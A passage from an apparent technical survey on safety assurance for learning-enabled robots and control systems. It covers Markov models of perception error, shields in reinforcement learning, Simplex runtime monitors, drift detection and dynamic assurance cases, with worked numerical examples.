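| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become transition probabilities in a Markov chain. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, the controller uses these estimates to choose a steering action, and the aircraft moves from its true position. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

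A reader can trace one failure by hand in the published model. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.27 the controller steers right, usually because the network has classified "straight" as "left". If the network outputs "left" again now that the aircraft points right, the controller may steer right again and take the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. The probability that the aircraft exceeds this limit within two steps is about 1%.

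This figure holds only if the two misreadings are independent, but glare or a faded line that causes a misreading in one image will probably still be there in the next. If every false "left" were followed by another, the two-step probability would be about 9%, even though the network's error rates on the original test images would be the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent images from a fixed distribution, and they call relaxing this assumption a challenge for future research.

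Persistent errors also weaken the added safeguard, a check on the network's internal values. The check accepts 82.1% of the images, and accuracy is higher on those (76% instead of 70% for heading). When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. In the model, rejections are independent, so the probability of three in a row is only 0.6%. The real system might stop far more often when the sun shines into the camera, because the same glare would affect each new image.

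Developers can measure how perception errors persist if they record video instead of separate images. They can then estimate error rates for each combination of true state and previous reading, and add the previous reading to the model's state. This would multiply the number of states in the taxiing model by up to 15 and leave fewer images for each estimate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead builds a separate error model for each environment condition, which works better for long-lasting conditions, such as a full day of fog, than for brief ones, such as two seconds of glare.

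The tables also have sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but within two hours they could do this only for horizon settings up to 4. Without intervals, PRISM handled a setting of 30 in less than 0.1 seconds. The interval calculation also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, in 398 images with the aircraft on the far left of the taxiway, the network never placed it to the right of the centre line. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of this error could still be 0.75%, and in the model a single such error can steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

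### From the simulator to the world

Developers can simulate enough runs to make sampling error very small. After a million simulated visits to an obstacle with a crash rate of 10%, the 95% interval runs from 9.94% to 10.06%. However, this interval is for the crash rate in the simulator. If the real floor is more slippery and the true rate is 14%, more simulation will narrow the interval around 10% without bringing the estimate closer to 14%.

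The navigation policy that He and colleagues trained collided almost five times as often on a physical robot as in simulation, so an assurance case based on simulated data needs an argument about how wrong the simulator could be. For the four-state robot, the 5% claim holds as long as the crash probability near an obstacle is at most 0.127. If the simulator gives 0.1, the claim still holds when the real value is up to 27% higher.

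Engineers can test that margin directly. If 10% of encounters with obstacles end in a crash, they need about 490 real encounters. They can stage these instead of running the roughly 1,200 full missions it would take for that many to occur naturally. The staged encounters have to resemble natural ones in speed, lighting and type of obstacle, or the test introduces a new gap between test conditions and real missions.

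A policy can also move into parts of the world where the model has little data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) points out that current estimates of the error in learned models often assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment. In one hypothetical example, a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

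An interval MDP provides a simple form of this protection. In the method that Schnitzer and colleagues describe, an action that nobody has tried in a given state gets the interval from 0 to 1 for every possible next state. If the shortcut could lead to a collision, the checker uses the worst case, in which it does, and this raises the bound for any policy that takes the shortcut. The protection works only if the model includes a collision as a possible outcome. If the modellers left it out because they did not know about the forklifts, the checker cannot account for it. Even good data can go out of date when the floor wears or the traffic changes, so somebody has to check for such changes while the robot is in use.

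## Shields that restrict what the learner may do

The checks described so far apply to one trained policy, so developers have to repeat them whenever they retrain it. Developers can instead restrict the actions that any policy may take. The central claim of the assurance case then changes from "this policy is safe" to "everything the learner may do is safe". This claim can still hold after retraining because it does not depend on the network's weights.

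A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that are too risky according to a model. To support the new claim, engineers delete the blocked actions from the MDP and compute the maximum probability of failure over all remaining policies. Without a shield, this maximum is often close to 1. For the four-state robot, a shield that stops the robot from driving on when it is near an obstacle lowers the maximum from 3.9% to 0.84%.

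The shield also changes what the third premise requires. Developers must now show that every action passes through the shield before reaching the motors, instead of showing that the model contains the deployed policy. This is usually easier, because a simple shield is a lookup table that engineers can test entry by entry.

### Assured reinforcement learning

*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) presents a four-step method that restricts the learner before training starts. In the main example, a robot collects flags in a building where security cameras watch four of the doorways. If a camera detects the robot, the mission ends. The owners want the robot to reach its goal with probability at least 0.75 and to collect more than two flags on average.

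1. Engineers build an abstract MDP from what they already know. Each state combines a whole room or hall with the number of flags collected so far, and each action is a move to a neighbouring room. This gives 448 states instead of 14,976.
2. A program searches for abstract policies that meet the requirements, written in PCTL. An abstract policy fixes which exit the robot takes in each state. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁹ of them, so the program drew 10,000 at random and checked them with PRISM. Only 14 met both requirements.
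3. The program discards any policy that another one matches on both objectives and beats on at least one. The rest form a trade-off front, from which the owners choose.
4. The chosen policy becomes a set of rules. If it never enters room A, the program removes the action "north" from the square just south of that room's door. Within the rules, the robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the flags and the best place to cross each doorway.

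The researchers trained the robot under three abstract policies from the Pareto front and once without any rules. It earned a reward of 1 for each flag and 1 for reaching the goal, and it lost its flags if a camera caught it.

| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
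| B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

All three restricted robots matched the values PRISM calculated for their abstract policies. The unrestricted robot did not meet the 0.75 requirement, and policy C outperformed it on both measures with much less training.

The rules slowed learning in the second case study, a simulated system that helps a person with dementia wash their hands. The system gives voice prompts, which can cause distress, and should call a caregiver on 5% to 20% of occasions. Unrestricted learning almost never called the caregiver and produced a distress score of 8.31. Under the three abstract policies tested, the system called the caregiver on 8% to 18% of occasions, with distress scores between 1.38 and 2.17. But training took 100 million episodes instead of 1 million, because the rules often prevented a prompt, so the system had fewer chances to learn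 which voice worked best.

Under one of these policies, the trained system called the caregiver with probability 0.18 rather than the 0.17 that PRISM had calculated. Mason and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training. It is harmless here, but it shows that the guarantee does not cover everything the learner may do. The abstract model of the building also omits some permitted behaviour. In the model, the robot always crosses doorways at the edge of the camera's view, where detection is least likely. A robot that enters and leaves room B once in this way escapes detection there with probability 0.95² = 0.90. The rules also allow it to cross in full view of the camera, which lowers the probability to 0.85² = 0.72, below the requirement.

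Mason and colleagues state that their method assumes enough training to find an optimal policy. Developers who want a claim that holds for any policy could put the full-view probabilities into the abstract model, although even fewer abstract policies would then pass.

### Shields that rule out failure

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct shields that cover every permitted action. These shields permit an action only if the system can still avoid failure afterwards, whatever the environment does, and they use no probabilities to decide this.

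One example is a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If the controller opens it at 93 litres, the level can rise to 99 before the valve can close. At 94 litres it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93.

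A program finds a shield's limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. It starts with the set of failed states and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state from which the environment can force the system into the set, whichever action the controller chooses. When no more states can be added, the states outside the set are safe, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a safe state.

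The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. The second arrangement works with an already trained policy. However, a learner whose mistakes the shield always corrects may never learn to avoid them, so Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield has to stay in place after training. An assurance case must therefore treat the shield as part of the deployed system.

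The experiments compared shielded and unshielded learners on grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and a submarine video game. The shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less, but these were small problems with simple safety rules.

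### Shields that allow some risk

No shield of this kind exists for the four-state robot, because even turning near an obstacle carries a 2% chance of an immediate crash. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model checker to calculate the risk of each action. They define it as the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and the safest available action at every later step. The shield permits an action if

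δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in that state)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. A shield with δ = 1 permits only the safest actions, and one with δ = 0 permits everything.

Near an obstacle, driving on has a risk of 0.8 × 0.84% + 10% = 10.7%, and turning has a risk of 2.8%. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks driving on because half of 10.7%, or 5.3%, is more than 2.8%. With δ = 0.2, the shield permits driving on because the scaled risk is only 2.1%.

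Jansen and colleagues tried the method on the video game Pac-Man. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observed games. They left out of the model the dots that Pac-Man collects, because the dots do not affect safety. For one maze, this reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They calculated risks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in a learned model build up over longer horizons.

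During 300 training games, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, and from 4% to 40% in a larger one with two. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four, Pac-Man never won, with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. The shield still improved the average score in every maze.

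### How permitted risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If a shield permits an action with a 1% chance of failure and the agent takes it 100 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The shield allows the action every time because it calculates the risk as if the agent will be careful from then on. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make failure very likely.

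*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a four-step task and a 10% limit on total risk. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action and one that fails 10% of the time. If the shield assumes that the agent will choose safe actions later, it permits the risky action at every step, and an agent that always takes it fails 34% of the time.

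If a shield is a fixed table, engineers can deal with this by computing the maximum over all the policies it permits. The four-state robot's maximum is 0.84% with δ = 0.5 and 3.9% with δ = 0.2, so only the shield with δ = 0.5 would satisfy a 1% limit. The value of δ alone is not evidence of safety, because the same δ can give very different maximums in different models.

A shield can also keep a running total of how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*). Suppose the four-state robot may crash on at most 3.5% of missions. The safest policy crashes on 0.84%, which leaves 2.66 percentage points. The robot meets a first obstacle with probability 0.3, and driving on there raises its crash probability from 2.8% to 10.7%. This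 adds 0.3 × (10.7 − 2.8), or about 2.4 points, to the total, so the shield permits it. Driving on at a second obstacle would add almost 0.6 points more and exceed the limit, so the robot has to turn from then on. Its overall crash probability is 3.2%.

Heck and colleagues call this shield optimistic because it assumes that the agent would have chosen the safest actions if chance had led it elsewhere. This assumption can be wrong. For example, chance might send a robot into a left or a right corridor with equal probability, where each corridor has a safe detour and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in one corridor, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other.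 Permitting both shortcuts therefore allows the policy that always crashes, while blocking either one interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit between 0 and 1 in every MDP and leave every policy that meets the limit unchanged. They keep the guarantee and accept some unnecessary blocking. Their "offline" shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds each choice recorded from earlier runs only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. An "online" version does this while the agent is in use, but only between runs. It must not add choices during a run, because one run could then unlock the left shortcut and another the right.

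The next table shows results for a simulated delivery drone with a 20% limit. The agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. The additive shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' rule that uses the difference between risks instead of their ratio.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Additive | 24.0% | all |
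| Only the safest actions | 0% | 21% |
| Online | 16.0% | 54% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 66% |

The additive shield had no effect here. The offline shield used the whole risk allowance and restricted the agent much less than the strictest shield did. The new shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, but even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second.

### Shields that prevent progress

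A shield that blocks too much can stop the robot from doing its job. If the four-state robot could wait on clear floor forever, the lowest risk there would be zero. Setting off carries a small risk, which stays above zero when multiplied by any positive δ, so the shield would never let the robot leave. The δ rule likewise blocked every risky choice from the start in Heck and colleagues' experiments, where a policy with no risk always existed.

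Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This can work when every action has some risk, but an assurance case then has to use the maximum for the lowest δ the software can reach. Lowering δ does not help the waiting robot, because the shield blocks setting off until δ reaches zero and then blocks nothing.

Changing the safety property, which they also suggest, works better here. If failure means crashing on the way to the goal or never reaching it, setting off has the lowest possible risk, so the shield permits it. The shield still cannot make the robot leave, because waiting one more step and then setting off has the same calculated risk. The assurance case therefore needs separate evidence that the trained policy finishes its missions.

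### What the shield can observe

The calculations above assume the shield always has the true state. In the submarine game, the learner received only the picture on the screen, but the shield got the depth and remaining oxygen directly from the simulator. A real robot's shield must rely on sensors. If the four-state robot's sensor misses one obstacle in ten at random, the shield will not stop the robot from driving on at those obstacles, and the maximum crash probability is again 1.17%.

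A cautious shield blocks any action that would be too risky in at least one state consistent with the sensor reading, but in fog this may leave the robot with almost no allowed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) instead proposes shields that use noisy sensor readings to adjust the policy, without sorting actions strictly into safe and unsafe. Engineers can also keep a simple shield and add the sensor's errors to the model before computing the maximum, as was done for the 1.17% figure. They then have to show that the error rates are right and that errors do not persist from one reading to the next.

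### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield and the calculation that justifies it usually share a model, so a mistake in the model affects both. This is explicit in Alshiekh and colleagues' construction: if the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the safety guarantee no longer applies. In the water tank example, an inflow of 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, would be enough to cause an overflow after the valve opens at 93 litres.

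A shield built from a wrong model can make the robot less safe than having no shield. If turning on a wet floor caused a crash 20% of the time and driving straight on still caused one 10% of the time, a shield built for a dry floor would force the robot to turn, which is the more dangerous action.

When probabilities are estimated from data, engineers can check whether the uncertainty affects the shield's decisions. The chance of an immediate crash when driving on is estimated from the 500 recorded missions to be between 5.8% and 14.2%. If the figures for turning are exact, a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks driving on at both ends of this range. With δ = 0.2, it permits driving on at the lower end and blocks it at the upper end, so a cautious designer would block it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) studies robust shields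 for agents that learn from recorded data, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies shields with learned models.

Missing variables are harder to handle. In a companion paper, *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications* (2017), Mason and colleagues note that their guarantee may fail if the abstract model omits something relevant. They planned to have the learner report discrepancies so that engineers could update the model and repeat the verification. But the learner could report a discrepancy only after encountering it, which may be too late if the discrepancy is dangerous.

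Reviewers may find some omissions earlier if they can read the shield, but a lookup table with hundreds of thousands of entries is almost as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, convert such tables into small decision trees. The first tree sorts states into four groups: "safe" if every action has an acceptable risk, "critical" if only some do, "dangerous" if none do, and "unsafe" if a failure has already happened. The four-state robot's position near an obstacle is critical with a 5% limit on the risk of an action and dangerous with a 2% limit. At 2%, the shield falls back on turning, the least risky action.

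A second tree shows which actions the shield permits within a group. If a user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program lists the most likely paths to failure until their total probability reaches the limit. With a 5% limit, one path is enough to explain why the shield blocks driving on, because a robot that drives on has a 10% probability of crashing immediately.

For a simulated three-lane highway, the lookup table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. In the two-level version, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45. If a reviewer reads that a state is safe whenever the next car is more than 10 metres away, they can ask why speed does not matter and may discover that the model leaves it out. Rieder and colleagues measured clarity by tree size and left a study with human readers for future work, so it is not yet known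 how often reviewers would notice such a gap.

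## Runtime monitors and the upkeep of the case after deployment

A shield built from a wrong model can force a robot into the more dangerous action. A model that was right at first can also become wrong in service, because floors wear smooth, staff rearrange corridors and managers raise speed limits. The last premise of the argument is therefore that either operation stays within the model or a runtime check intervenes. To support this premise, developers add a runtime monitor, a component that observes the running system and reports violations, rising risk or broken assumptions. They also have to decide how each report affects the assurance case.

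### What a monitor can check

A violation monitor checks whether the system has broken its requirement. For the hospital robot, it could count the seconds spent blocking a fire exit and raise an alarm at 60. It doesn't use a model, so it still works when the model is wrong. Its alarm comes too late to prevent a crash, but developers can compare the number of failures it logs in real use with the computed probability.

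An assumption monitor checks whether the conditions assumed in the calculation still hold, such as the speed limit, the type of floor or how often the robot meets obstacles. These checks give direct evidence of whether operation stays within the model. An alarm means that the computed probability may no longer apply to the robot, not necessarily that the robot is in danger.

A risk monitor estimates how likely a violation is from the current situation. For the four-state robot that drives on, the probability of eventually crashing is 3.9% on clear floor and 13.2% near an obstacle, so a monitor with a 10% limit would intervene near every obstacle, while there is still time to act. The estimate is only as accurate as the model, so a risk monitor needs an assumption monitor alongside it.

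In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) likewise want monitors to cover assumptions, safety conditions and closeness to known failures. They caution that some verified properties cannot be monitored, because they depend on hidden states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate. A limit such as "at most 1% of missions end in a crash" is also hard to monitor, because no single mission can violate it. A monitor can only record crashes, and it takes hundreds of missions to show that the rate is too high.

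### Handing control to a trusted backup

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safe. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over. Lui Sha described this architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and Crenshaw (2008) presents Simplex as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems. Simplex consists of an unverified high-performance controller, a safe controller that typically stops the system or performs other basic manoeuvres, and a monitor that switches between them. Unlike a shield, which usually corrects single actions, Simplex leaves the safe controller in charge until the danger has passed.

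*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the Simplex architecture to neural network controllers. In one case study, a simulated rover drives between obstacles to a target, and the backup controller brakes, turns the rover to a safe heading and moves off slowly enough to stay safe. The backup can guarantee safety only if it takes over while the rover still has room to stop. The states where this is true form its recoverable region.

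The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 0.2 metres to stop. With a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus 0.01 metres for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensor beams, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away when the rover is at full speed. Every tenth of a second, the switching logic simulates one step of the network's chosen action. If that step would take the rover out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over.

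In the original Simplex design, once the backup took over, it stayed in control until someone re-enabled the other controller. Phan and colleagues' system returns control to the network once every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents rapid switching back and forth. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs.

The rover's safety argument, like one based on a shield, still holds after retraining, but it depends on the braking rate. If a wet floor halved that rate, the rover would need 0.4 metres to stop, which is the whole safety distance.

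### Estimating risk when the state is hidden

Phan and colleagues assume that the system's full state is known. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) drops this assumption. In its main example, an aircraft is about to land and a maintenance vehicle may be crossing the runway. A perception module reports the vehicle's position, but its reports are sometimes wrong.

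Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that the vehicle is on the runway. The module reports "clear" 95% of the time when the runway is clear and 10% of the time when the vehicle is on it. After one report of "clear", the probability that the vehicle is there is

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 4.3%

If landing would then cause a collision half the time, the risk is 2.2%.

The 30% may depend on whether the driver has permission to cross, and the probability of that may be unknown. An MDP can represent this as a choice with no probability attached. If the chance is 30% with permission and 5% without, the risk after the report is 2.2% or 0.3% respectively. The monitor should use the higher figure.

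Keeping track of all such possibilities can take a lot of memory, because each new choice may split every earlier estimate in two. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2*n* + 1 states for which a monitor has to keep 2ⁿ separate estimates, so a model with 41 states can require more than a million estimates. Dropping unlikely states to save memory is unsafe, because a dropped state may be the only one that fits the next reading, and the resulting error in the estimated risk has no upper limit.

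They therefore turn the problem into ordinary model checking. The program copies the model once for each reading so far, and the copies represent successive moments. Any run that conflicts with a reading goes back to the start, and in the last copy each state leads to "failure" with a probability equal to its risk. The maximum probability of reaching "failure" is then the highest risk that fits the readings. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of readings.

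The time limit was one second per reading. On an airport model with 20,232 states, tracking the estimates directly exceeded this limit before the 100th reading in all 50 test sequences. The model-checking method completed all 50 and needed at most 0.16 seconds for the 100th reading. On a version with 41,820 states, the same method reached the 500th reading in only 11 of 50 sequences. Direct tracking worked better on a 377,101-state model of one robot avoiding another, because it kept only about three estimates on average. Developers therefore have to measure the response time on their own model.

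The paper's definitions treat 0/0 as 0, so a sequence of readings that is impossible in the model has a risk of zero. This convention would be dangerous in a deployed monitor, because observing such a sequence is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The monitor should instead report a broken assumption.

### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a sensor's or a network's errors without a model of how they arise. For example, a robot might estimate its distance to an obstacle from a camera image. Developers record its estimates on 99 visits to obstacles and compare them with the true distances. If the 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the next error will be at most 12 centimetres with probability at least 90%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, and 90 of those places are within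 the bound. A monitor can then subtract 12 centimetres from every estimate before deciding whether the robot has to brake.

The method assumes that the visits are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new visits is equally likely. New lighting or a retrained policy that approaches obstacles faster can break this assumption. Successive images from a single approach are not exchangeable with images from separate visits, because one patch of glare can affect the whole sequence.

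Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over visits. If a fifth of arrivals are fast, the bound could hold for every slow arrival and fail for half of the fast ones. Zheng and colleagues point to bounds that vary with the system's state, which can reduce this problem but need enough data for each kind of state. High confidence also requires many recorded visits, at least 999 for a 99.9% bound.

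### Which cases a monitor misses

A detection rate alone is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the four-state robot has learned to drive on at obstacles, and a monitor makes it turn on 90% of its visits to them. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to how dangerous the visit is, the robot behaves like the earlier policy that turned with probability 0.9, and its crash probability per mission falls from 3.9% to about 1.2%.

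Now suppose the monitor misses exactly the 10% of visits in which driving on leads to a crash. The chance of a crash per visit is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118, and the robot returns to clear floor with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The crash probability per mission is then

0.3 × 0.118 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.855) = 4.8%

The robot would be safer without the monitor. The monitor prevents none of the crashes caused by driving on, and it makes the robot turn in the other visits, where driving on would have been safe and turning has a 2% chance of a crash.

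Here are some cases in between, all with the same 90% detection rate:

| Visits the monitor misses | Crash rate when driving on in those visits | Crash probability per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmless ones | 0% | 0.8% |
| A random tenth | 10% | 1.2% |
| Only fast arrivals | 40% | 2.4% |
| Exactly the dangerous ones | 100% | 4.8% |

The monitor does more harm than good if driving on would cause a crash in more than about 79% of the missed visits. This is an extreme case, but misses often coincide with danger. Glare that hides an obstacle from the policy may also hide it from the monitor, especially if both use the same camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, so it recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

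Developers therefore need to measure the miss rate on dangerous visits separately, and existing data may not be enough. The robot's 500 recorded missions include 20 crashes. Even if the monitor would have caught all 20, its miss rate on such visits could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. About 300 staged dangerous encounters without a miss would lower this bound to 1%.

A correct alarm can also come too late. At full speed, Phan and colleagues' rover would use up its 0.2-metre safety distance if braking started a quarter of a second late. The model has to include such delays. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' published PRISM model of a nuclear inspection robot, a safety controller is supposed to stop the robot immediately after a critical radiation reading. But the safety controller and the navigator are separate modules, and PRISM chooses at random between commands that are ready in this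 type of model. After a critical reading on patrol, the robot is therefore as likely to drive to the next waypoint as to stop, and if the reading there is normal, the emergency stop never happens.

The backup has to be safe as well. Phan and colleagues' other main case study is an artificial pancreas, where the backup turns off the insulin pump. This cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the system has to switch early. Their check covers only dangerously low blood sugar, so the guarantee does not apply to the high blood sugar that could result if the pump stays off too long.

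### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes the real system differ from its model. It is slow to detect from crashes. Suppose the four-state robot always turns near obstacles, and a new storage policy raises its chance of meeting an obstacle from 0.3 to 0.45. Its crash probability rises from 0.84% to 1.6%, which exceeds a 1% limit, yet the developers would still expect less than one crash over 57 missions.

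In those 57 missions, however, the robot leaves clear floor about 100 times and meets an obstacle about 45 of those times. The model predicts 30, and if it were correct, a count of 45 or more would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 such samples. An assumption monitor that counts obstacles can therefore raise an alarm before anyone gets hurt.

Checking repeatedly causes false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level raises one about every 20 days even if nothing has changed, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. The confidence sequences described earlier avoid this problem, but they take somewhat longer to detect a real change.

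The developers also have to choose what to count. If the robot meets as many obstacles as before but reaches more of them at high speed, the obstacle count will look normal while the risk rises. A detector that compares raw camera images with old ones might find such changes, but it would also react to a new carpet that does not affect safety. Zheng and colleagues note that a shift in the data does not necessarily mean that operation is unsafe, although it may invalidate the tests used to set a monitor's threshold. The 12-centimetre bound, for example, would need new measurements.

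### Checking again during operation

After an alarm, engineers can put the new probabilities into the model and run the checker again. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that automates this step for software that changes its own configuration. ENTRUST has five stages before deployment and two that repeat during operation.

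Before deployment, engineers verify the logic of the program that will manage changes to the system's configuration. They also draw an assurance argument in GSN, leaving gaps for evidence that depends on operating conditions. During operation, the program updates a model with new measurements, uses PRISM to find a configuration that meets the requirements, and fills the gaps with the results. The system stores every version of the argument, so an auditor can see what justified each configuration.

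One example is an underwater vehicle with three sensors, which must take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres and use at most 120 joules over that distance. In one test, a sensor slowed from four measurements per second to one. With the old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. PRISM analysed all 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, and the program switched to a different pair of sensors and a slightly higher speed.

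If this analysis finds no acceptable configuration or takes more than two seconds, the program sets the speed to zero. The researchers verified this fallback before deployment, so that part of the argument is complete. Analysing the three-sensor vehicle took less than 1.5 seconds, but the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors. The researchers consider their current tools suitable for up to a few hundred configurations.

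The four-state robot would use the same approach to choose between driving on and turning. At the new obstacle rate of 0.45, the crash probability is 7.0% if it drives on and 1.6% if it turns. Both exceed a 1% limit, so the robot would have to stop until someone clears the corridor or finds a better policy.

The evidence for ENTRUST comes from simulated failures in two prototypes, the underwater vehicle and a currency trading system. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are right and that the underlying vehicle or trading software works correctly. ENTRUST chooses among configurations that engineers defined in advance and does not retrain policies.

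### Reopening claims

Many changes are too large for a program to resolve alone. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework for continuous assurance, in which the assurance case changes with the system from design through later updates. Each claim that depends on operating conditions has a label linking it to a monitor. An assumption monitor checks sensor data or control behaviour. A confidence monitor tracks a score for the claim against a threshold, such as 0.95. If an assumption fails or the score falls below the threshold, the claim is marked as reopened and the log is attached to it.

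For example, in the inspection robot's model, each move has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. A mission has at most four moves, so the probability of entering one is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, which would support a claim of "at most 5%". If the rate in service logs were 2% per move, the bound would rise to 7.8% and the claim would have to be reopened.

Engineers would then collect the logs and changes and sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Estimates of the resources needed to produce new evidence, recorded at design time, would help them decide what to redo first. Checks that need few resources could run automatically, while people would review the claims with the most serious consequences.

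Abeywickrama and colleagues implemented only the design-time part of this framework. They modelled and verified the inspection robot with two tools and wrote a plugin that runs PRISM and turns its results into a GSN argument. They still have to link the other tool's results and insert the monitor labels by hand. They propose the runtime monitors, the confidence scores and the tools for analysing changes but have not built them, and they leave learned components for future work.

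The plugin keeps the argument consistent with PRISM's output, but it does not test whether the model is correct. It would just as readily produce an argument from the model in which the robot may drive on after a critical reading. As described, it also runs only when someone saves the properties file, so an engineer who corrects a probability in the model has to save that file again to update the argument.

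Reopening the whole case after every change would be impractical. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets the same specification at its interface, while a change in how the model represents the world may invalidate several claims at once. Here is how this could work for the four-state robot:

| Event | Claims to reopen | Until they are settled |
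|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | computed crash probability, monitor's miss rate | keep the old policy |
| More obstacles than the model predicts | environment probabilities and all results based on them | restrict the robot to emptier areas |
| New camera | perception errors, monitor's miss rate | keep the old camera |
| Harm that no formula covers | list of hazards, safety properties | take the robot out of service |

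### Retraining and continued learning

Phan and colleagues also let the network learn while the backup is driving. At each step, a simulator computes what would have happened if the network had been in control, and the network receives a large penalty if its action would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. After about 71,000 such updates, they tested the rover's network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

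The penalty seems essential. In tests on a pendulum, the researchers trained some controllers only on the safe actions that replaced their mistakes. These controllers chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. This supports Alshiekh and colleagues' warning that a learner may never learn to avoid mistakes that a shield always corrects.

A system that learns continuously cannot rely on a full check of every new policy. Checking the bridge maintenance policy took 51 seconds, and at that rate checking 71,000 updates would take about six weeks. The developers can instead base the safety claim on the switching logic and the backup, which do not change. Alternatively, they can let a copy of the policy learn in the background and put it into service only after it passes the same checks the old one passed.

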